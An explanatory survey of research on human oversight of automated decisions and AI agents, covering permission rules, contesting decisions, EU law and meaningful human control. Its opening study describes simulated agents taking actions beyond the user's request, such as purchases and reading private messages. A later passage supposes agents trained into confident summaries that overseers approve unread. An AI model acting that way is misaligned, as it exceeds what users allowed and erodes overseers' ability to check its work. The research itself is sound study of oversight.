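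Yan tested permission rules for AI agents with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including email and an airport trip. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and left the user to decide on the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

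| | Approve every action | AI model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approvals when a prompt showed an overreach action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, though after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group asked to approve every action was statistically reliable. The rules had little effect because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Users individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

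It is unclear why people with rules approved more. People who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole difference for the lounge pass, which 19 of the 31 people who saw the prompt approved. Even if the other four people in the group had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% and 39% in the other groups. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt protected and looked less closely, but the experiment didn't test this. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan assigned everyone recruited late to the rules group.

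The number of prompts doesn't explain the result either. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach actions, whereas habituation would have led it to approve more. But the average session took only about eleven minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. In the second group, the AI model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, and people still approved nearly half of them, so detecting overreach isn't enough to prevent it.

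People may have wanted some of the actions they approved. A traveller might be glad of $12 travel insurance she hadn't asked for, particularly in a simulation where she doesn't have to pay for it. Yan had asked participants beforehand how they would want an agent to handle similar actions, and the results in the rules group matched those preferences about as well as in the other two groups. Overreach therefore measures whether the agent stayed within its task, not whether the user made a mistake.

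People who use agents at work say that what they let an agent do depends heavily on the situation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants considered how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and more reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. They also said they were unsure what agents did behind the scenes. Because these are people's own accounts, they don't show how often people notice a harmful request when they are in a hurry.

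Users also care when they are prompted. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work during a task instead of only at the end. In the letter example, a prompt after the first step could have shown the officer the filtered list while it was still easy to correct.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. If the officer has approved two hundred emails without reading them, an agent that learns from her clicks could start sending emails without asking. The researchers also recommend that prompts let people say whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Similarly, some participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to propose a different action when a prompt interrupted them, but they could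 only accept or reject the one on the screen.

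## How can people contest a decision made with AI?

In the experiments described so far, people saw the AI's output while they could still act on it. The person a decision is about usually learns of it afterwards, from a letter. Suppose a woman in an EU country claims housing benefit, and the agency's software estimates the risk that she has undeclared earnings. The agency automatically refuses claims with a risk above 0.60. Hers is 0.66, partly because her record still lists two employers, although she left one of them in March.

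People can challenge this refusal in three ways. A caseworker who sees it before the letter goes out can override it, as the child welfare workers in Pennsylvania did with some wrong risk scores. The claimant can appeal once she has the letter. A group such as a tenants' association can challenge the software itself, for example by showing that it makes mistakes whenever an old employer stays on file. An override or an appeal may fix one claim without changing the software. A group can find such a pattern only if it has information about many claims, and the agency may be the only one that has it.

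A decision process is contestable if it lets people challenge a decision and have it changed. Contestability differs from explanation, because the agency could explain the refusal well and still offer no way to appeal. It also differs from recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was right, while someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong. Recourse advice for the claimant might be to reduce the deposits in her bank account. These include €300 a month from her sister, who is repaying a loan, so following the advice would mean giving up her own money.

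Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that an organisation has less reason to help someone contest a decision than to advise them on getting a better one next time, because evidence of an error could damage trust in the organisation or expose it to legal claims. The two tasks also need different information, because advice has to concern things the person can change, while their best ground for an appeal may be something they can't, such as their ethnicity.

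### What the claimant needs at each stage

| Stage | What the claimant gets | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying that software refused the claim, with the deadline for an appeal | She doesn't know there is an automated decision to contest |
| Reasons | "Signs of undeclared earnings: two employers, regular deposits" | She has to guess what to dispute |
| Access to the data | A copy of her record, which still lists the old employer | She can't find the mistake |
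| A channel | A form, phone line or office that accepts her old employer's letter as evidence | She has proof but nowhere to send it |
| A reviewer | A caseworker who can correct the record and pay the claim | Someone reads the letter and confirms the refusal |
| A reply | An answer that deals with the employer's letter, and back payment if she wins | She doesn't know whether anyone considered it |

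When someone contests a decision, who reviews it matters most. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as involvement by someone with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output. A clerk who can only run the same software on the same record lacks both. The agency also has to correct the record at its source, or the applicant may be refused again next month.

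The table covers only the appeal, but contestability can begin much earlier. Alfrink (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, calls AI systems contestable if they are open to human intervention throughout their life and emphasise a dialogue with decision subjects. In this framework, developers build in safeguards that limit what both the system and its operators can do, and operators can correct or override decisions. Decision subjects have explanations, a way to request human intervention, and tools for examining the system. Third parties can use the same tools and make the same requests on behalf of individuals or groups, so the framework covers the tenants' association as well as the claimant.

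Under the framework, organisations should also involve the people affected by a system when they design it and choose its data. At that stage, a claimants' group might have warned the agency that old employers often stay on file. But these are design recommendations, and Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that practitioners had tested little of this knowledge.

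### Why an explanation may not win the appeal

The claimant's letter gives reasons, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations don't supply grounds for reversing a decision. Many researchers have assumed instead that better explanations would help people like her to win. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument depends on separating three decisions that could differ.

| | What it depends on | In the benefit claim |
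|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct decision | The fact the agency wants to know | Pay, because she has no undeclared earnings |
| Epistemically correct decision | The true probability, given accurate values for the facts the software uses | Refuse only if that probability is above 0.60 |
| Actual decision | The model's estimate, given the values on file | Refuse, because 0.66 is above 0.60 |

Here "correct" means only that the decision fits the agency's own aims and threshold. Someone could still object that a threshold of 0.60 is too low, but they would be disputing the rule. Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for contesting a decision that an agency should accept without changing its rules.

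Suppose the claimant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the agency would have paid if her monthly deposits had been €10 lower. This doesn't show that refusing her claim was wrong, even if she reasonably thinks that €10 shouldn't decide whether someone can pay the rent. If two almost identical claims deserve the same answer, the software must have got one of them wrong, but the error could be approving the hypothetical claim with the lower deposits. Any fixed threshold also produces pairs of almost identical claims with different outcomes.

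Feature attributions have a similar weakness. If LIME shows that a longer tenancy raised her estimated risk, she may rightly suspect that it should have lowered it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict means the model's estimates are wrong for some cases near hers. Her own estimate may still be accurate, or it may be inaccurate but on the correct side of 0.60. They reach the same conclusion about Anchors, the method that finds rules. If a rule it finds conflicts with a sound human rule, this can show that the software decides some similar cases wrongly, but not that it decided hers wrongly.

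All this assumes that the claimant's intuition is right, and often it won't be. For instance, a borrower with a very high income might be a worse risk because the income comes from irregular self-employment.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that go further. The simplest shows that an input value is wrong. For example, the claimant uses a letter from her old employer to prove that she has only one job, and the caseworker corrects the record and runs the model again. If the risk falls to 0.52, the agency has to pay her under its own rule, unless it wants to question the model it relied on to refuse her. If the risk falls only to 0.62, the correction doesn't change the result.

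To contest the decision on this ground, she has to see her record and find out what the model would output if the values in it were different. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them test a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers that start the training process. Suppose the agency trains 100 models on the same data by the same process, varying only such choices, and all of them perform about equally well in tests. For this claimant, 70 refuse and 30 pay. If refusal is what her data warrant, 30 models are wrong, and if payment is, 70 are wrong. The chance that the process produces a model that gets her case wrong is therefore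 at least

min(share that refuse, share that pay) = min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a principled ground for contesting the decision. It seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. The 30% is a minimum for the whole process of picking a model. Once the agency has picked one that refuses her, the refusal is wrong only if her data warrant payment, and the formula doesn't give the probability that they do. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove much either, because they could have learned the same mistake from the same past investigations.

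The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the software never considered. The claimant has a signed agreement for the loan to her sister, but the software has no field for it, so even an error-free record would show only unexplained deposits. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and handwritten notes. The researchers also prove that decisions based on more evidence contain no more errors on average than decisions based on less.

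That proof assumes the decision-maker weighs the extra evidence perfectly. The bail judges in the previous studies also had facts that the risk score left out, and most of their overrides did worse than the score. People who appeal also tend to submit only the facts that help them. The loan agreement is still strong evidence, because it explains the deposits that raised her risk. But nobody can calculate exactly how far it should lower the 0.66, so she and the caseworker have to argue about it.

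Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that supplying all this has drawbacks. The agency would have to train many models and respond to each new piece of evidence, and what-if access could expose a company's trade secrets. Such access could also help a dishonest claimant work out which false answers would succeed, which is a good reason to limit the number of queries.

### When a counterfactual does give grounds

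Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals. Their main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, that supports his challenge, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough on its own.

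This conflicts less with Freiesleben and colleagues' argument than it seems. They set discrimination aside and ask whether a decision fits the agency's own aims and data. Huang and Grote also require weaker evidence, which only has to justify a review, even if it wouldn't overturn the decision.

Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A rejected applicant might have got the job if he'd had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A program that searches for the smallest change may report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if the program doesn't rank it as the smallest change. An employer could also choose to disclose only the harmless explanation, a practice the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

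Ruling out discrimination soon becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows, because someone has to test them in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three characteristics give 7 combinations to change, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting decision subjects test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, which is close to Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access. A person who suspects a particular kind of discrimination can then test for it directly.

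### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether they included an explanation, whether a human expert oversaw the process, whether Kim could contest the initial decision, the decision-maker or neither, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Participants rated how fair the information and the procedure were.

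Explanations made the information seem fairer, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. People's ratings of the procedure predicted their overall sense of fairness more strongly than their ratings of the information. A bank that wants to seem fair may therefore gain more from an appeals process than from a better explanation.

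But participants still didn't think Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings for voice and influence were negative in every version.

| | No way to contest | Contest the initial decision | Contest the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The participants judged a short story about someone else and had no loan of their own at stake. The result for human oversight may also depend on the human's role. According to the later paper by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, the expert in Kim's story handled only cases where the AI's confidence was low.

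That later study asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an AI as more capable and more benevolent than an AI deciding alone. People who rated the decision-maker as more capable and honest also rated the process as fairer. Earlier comparisons of the two arrangements had mixed results, so it is still unclear when adding a human makes a process seem fairer.

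People generally prefer to have a human, rather than an algorithm, review their appeals. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This reason is understandable, but it doesn't suggest that human reviewers are more accurate, since a claimant with a bad case would also like a reviewer she can persuade.

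### The people who help with an appeal

Participants in these experiments read descriptions of contesting a decision and then rated them. Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people contest decisions in practice. They interviewed people seeking land deeds in villages near Chennai, India, and people seeking affordable housing near Boston, along with officials, lawyers and other helpers. Neither process used algorithms, but the researchers chose them because governments are developing algorithmic tools for housing and other public services.

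In the Indian villages, applicants from the Irula, a historically marginalised Indigenous community, lost income whenever they travelled to a government office. Officials sometimes claimed that an application had never arrived. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone, and residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Irula coordinators from a local organisation prepared applications, went with people to meetings and kept asking officials for an answer. They also organised letters from several families at once.

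Near Boston, people generally had ten days to respond to a letter from the housing authority, a short time for someone without a stable address. One case manager found staff asking a client for information that state rules didn't require. The main purpose of some appeals was for someone to sit down with the applicant and explain what the application needed.

A woman near Boston successfully appealed a refusal of priority status, but when asked later why the authority had refused her, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. The woman said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was an immigrant, felt grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the research, concludes that an explanation was necessary for contesting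 a refusal but not sufficient. In this case, the explanation had to be clear to the case manager.

The researchers recruited many of the participants through these helpers, so the study may overstate how often people have one. As a small interview study, it also can't show how much the helpers improved anyone's chances. But it gives strong reason not to design an appeals process only for claimants who read the explanation on their own and then fill in a form.

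In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors to build and evaluate a tool that counselors can use to understand and contest the output of a system that detects welfare fraud. The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and a way to explore the model's predictions interactively. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand, and written with regard for how a client might feel on reading them. Schmude and colleagues conclude that explanations can help counselors find reasons to contest a decision and talk to clients about it, but that human intervention remains crucial.

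A counselor who has seen the same mistake before might need only minutes to find it in the file of the woman listed with two employers. Counselors who compare such cases could also give the tenants' association the evidence it needs to challenge the software.

### Legal rights in the European Union

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has covered decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, Article 22(3) generally gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The claimant would have a good case for using these rights, because the software refused her without a human decision.

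The loan applicant is in a weaker position because an officer made the final decision. Freiesleben and colleagues report that in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant would therefore have to find out how much the officer relied on the software. Huang and Grote note that a person may use a good prediction badly or make up for a bad one, so the applicant may have to contest the officer's reasoning as well as the software's prediction.

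In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court held that a person whose credit is scored automatically can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how different data would have changed the result, may be. Freiesleben and colleagues argue, however, that a counterfactual gives her little ground for having the decision reversed. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

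They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the stronger kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover the loan agreement, and a right to an explanation could include what-if access. They cite Recital 71, under which organisations should minimise errors, as support for disclosing disagreement between models. This last argument is the weakest, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights.

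Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. For most kinds of high-risk system, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed. It was originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 in the meantime, since the right depends on which systems count as high-risk.

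### Do appeals correct mistakes?

There is little evidence on whether appeals correct wrong decisions. Yurrita's two studies measured how fair a process seemed, and Karusala and colleagues studied people's experiences. An appeals process could seem fair and give people a good experience but still leave most wrong decisions in place.

An agency's own statistics can also mislead. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Fifty of the 200 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 30 of the 800 rightly refused. Reviewers reverse 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and 5 of the 30 correct ones.

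| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeed | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| Appeals decided correctly | 65 of 80 | 81% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The reviewers in this example do good work, but 160 people still don't get a benefit they should have received, and 150 of them never appealed. If the people who don't appeal are mostly those who fear officials, struggle with the language or have no case manager, appeals will correct mistakes least often for the people who most need the money. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the software works well. To learn how many refusals are wrong, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of them, including those nobody contested.

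## What do the findings mean for meaningful human control?

An appeal can correct a decision only after it is made, so many laws and guidelines also require a person to oversee an automated system while it is in use. Meaningful human control requires that people can understand, influence and answer for what the system does, not just formally approve it. In many of the experiments so far, people approved recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad, so approval alone does not show that a person has meaningful control.

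### From weapons to loan software

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars accepted the principle, but nobody had worked out in detail what engineers or legislators would have to do to follow it.

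Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They start from the point that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on, for example, may have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. The two philosophers then borrow an idea from work on free will, that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this idea to a chain of people and machines and derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

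Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. We can test for this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose the bank wants to refuse only people who can't afford the repayments. The recommendation should change if an applicant's debts were much lower, but not if she had the same finances and lived on a different street. Software that relies on her postcode fails this test, even if it is usually right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background.

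Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the software company's engineers know that their model is unreliable for recent immigrants but assume that loan officers will catch the errors. The officers know that they are responsible for their decisions but believe that the model works equally well for everyone. Then nobody meets the tracing condition, even though a competent person approved every refusal.

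Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. In the weapons debate, some scholars insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while another argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control earlier and from further away, but doubt that commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to do so. They also point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. For example, a bank that knowingly used its software to exclude an ethnic group would be in control of the software and to blame for the exclusion.

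### What an overseer needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account covers everyone from the designer to the user. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a narrower question: when can the person who oversees a system reduce its risks? They argue that she needs four things:

- the power to change what the system does, or at least its effects
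- enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it
- self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task
- fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk.

A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option". So does an override that everyone else ignores.

The experiments in the earlier sections bear on all four conditions.

| Condition | A result that bears on it | Approval is only formal when |
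|---|---|---|
| Power | Some users of Magentic-UI wanted to propose a different action but could only accept or reject the agent's | Her decision makes no difference to what happens |
| Knowledge | On ambiguous biographies, highlights didn't help people reject wrong answers | Nothing she can see or find out would reveal an error |
| Self-control | Over-reliance generally rose over a series of 50 biographies | The work is too dull or too fast for anyone to stay attentive |
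| Fitting intentions | People accepted fewer wrong answers to mazes when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Her employer rewards her only for clearing files |

Most of this research concerns knowledge, because researchers can easily change what is on a screen. An employer has more influence than an interface designer over an officer's authority, workload and incentives, so even a very good explanation can meet only part of the requirement.

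According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk if they have the power, the knowledge and the self-control to do so. An overseer who lacks any of these can't do her job properly, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the result.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

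- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

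These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The list in Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well. Sterz and colleagues note that it hardly addresses the overseer's intentions, and that it requires her to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the benefit claimant's case, an officer could interpret a risk of 0.66 correctly without noticing that the record lists an employer the claimant has left.

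Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator knew that a warning message alone didn't prove there was a fire. Teaching people a little about AI may not help either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario, with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, so the study can't show how a training course would affect an officer or a military analyst. It is still a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

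### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

One aim of human oversight is to stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight does this. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict applicants' performance. The "generic" AI used facts that included gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

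In the main experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or returned more money. About a third had no AI. The others saw grades from one of the two AIs for each applicant and each characteristic. With the generic AI, the screen could show two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also told people that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

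The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Before they saw any applicants, Germans and Italians had both tended to say they preferred people of their own nationality.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. This is weak evidence of blind acceptance, because someone who chose between the two applicants in each pair by tossing a coin would have agreed with the AI about half the time. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) even described the professionals as having largely ignored the advice. The more worrying result is that they didn't treat the discriminatory advice differently, despite the warning and the visible grades.

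They may have had a financial reason not to, because the experiment paid for performance and not for fairness, and the generic AI was right more often. It was right about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%, although the researchers didn't check these figures on a separate set of applicants. The 13 participants they later interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers had the power to intervene and the knowledge that the AI might discriminate, but they lacked the intention to prevent it, which a clearer explanation wouldn't give them.

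### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, as the EU's data protection law does. Others require officials to keep their own discretion. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, an agency that couldn't justify letting software refuse benefits by itself can still adopt the software by promising that a caseworker will review every refusal.

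The promise also affects who gets the blame. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man in 2020 after facial-recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The software's result was supposed to be only a lead for human investigators, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives did make mistakes, but blaming them drew attention away from the decision to use software that could produce false matches.

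The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. A loan officer who has nine minutes for each file and cannot see what the model used could easily be blamed in this way.

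Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general. The child welfare workers in Pennsylvania followed their tool less often when its score was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues. Sterz and colleagues mention such successes and warn against dismissing oversight before working out what makes it effective. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that would require comparing which systems agencies buy with and without an oversight rule, and experiments on interfaces can't provide that comparison. But the claim doesn't depend on people always failing, since an untested reviewer can make a system look safe even if she turns out to be good at the job.

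### Test the overseer, change the job or limit the system

Green proposes that before an agency relies on people to oversee an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues for writing such tests into the AI Act and cites an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

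A bank could run such a test with old applications whose outcomes it knows, but it would need a lot of them. Suppose an officer rejects 12 of 20 wrong recommendations. Her true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If she rejects 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. But if the software is right 90% of the time, she would have to review about 1,000 ordinary files to see 100 errors, which would take 25 days at 40 files a day. The bank could shorten the test by adding extra errors, but she might check more carefully if she saw errors more often than she does at work. The bank would also have to count the correct recommendations she rejects.

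If a bank officer oversees the software badly, the bank can change her job. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). More time per file would help only if the file contained useful information. Sterz and colleagues also warn that roles can conflict. A manager who has to hire the best candidates and also prevent unfairness may find that one duty interferes with the other. Accountability can backfire too. If the officer has to write a report only when she overrides the software, accepting its advice becomes the easier choice. The bank could instead ask her to justify a random sample of both kinds of decision.

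*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds research on job design to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It suggests that people who identify with the role and find it satisfying are more likely to have the right intentions. The proposals come partly from workshops, so whether happier overseers catch more errors still needs to be tested. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, as well as clearer rules on when to override the AI. In the hiring experiment, such data could have shown a German manager that he kept choosing Germans over better applicants.

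If neither better training nor a better-designed job makes oversight work, the remaining option is to limit where the system is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. Likewise, a bank that knew its model misjudged recent immigrants could stop using it on their applications.

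### Do agents wear down their overseers?

All these replies assume that a good overseer stays good at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge argued that unused skills deteriorate, and they apply this to people who use AI agents. They add that these users also follow less of what is happening and think less critically about it.

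Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also change the agents. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next user will find it easier to approve without looking. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim that anyone has observed it.

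The evidence for the main claim is indirect. This position paper relies on other people's studies, and none of the evidence it cites measures what the claim is about, which is how well the same people catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it. Some of the studies document automation bias or shortcuts at one moment. In one set of interviews, for example, developers treated passing tests as proof that code was right, but this doesn't show that they used to check more carefully. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. The paper also cites users' own reports of boredom and fading attention, and mixed evidence on loss of skill among doctors.

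Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose have been the subject of experiments described in earlier sections.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the AI's | Mixed: it helped in a pooled trial with two other designs, but people accepted more wrong advice about students |
| Answer questions about the assumptions behind an approval | Similar questions about an AI's plan reduced over-reliance |
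| Limit what an agent may do without approval | Users who set their own limits blocked less overreach than those who approved every action |
| Take breaks and rotate between tasks | Spreading cases over short sessions didn't clearly reduce over-reliance |
| Regularly do the work without AI | No experiment described so far tested this |
| Plant known errors to see whether the overseer catches them | No experiment described so far tested this as a remedy |

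Planted errors are the most useful of these for testing the main claim. If an officer caught 70% of them in January and 40% in June, with errors of similar difficulty, the bank would have evidence of a decline, whatever its cause. The bank would have to intercept each planted error before it reached an applicant. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal. For example, an officer who knows that the bank times her reviews can keep each file open longer without checking it more carefully.

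They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The objection that better technical alignment will make oversight unnecessary seems weaker, because it depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, while companies are already using agents.

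### When human review makes decisions worse

Even an alert and well-meaning reviewer can do harm if the software is better at the task than she is. Let p again be the share of recommendations that are right, and H and F the shares of wrong and right ones that she rejects. If there are only two possible decisions, her review raises accuracy only when

H × (1 − p) > F × p

Suppose she rejects 40% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, so she can clearly tell them apart to some extent.

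| In 1,000 applications | Software right on 750 | Software right on 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 40 |
| Right recommendations she overrules | 75 | 90 |
| Accuracy after her review | 77.5% | 85% |

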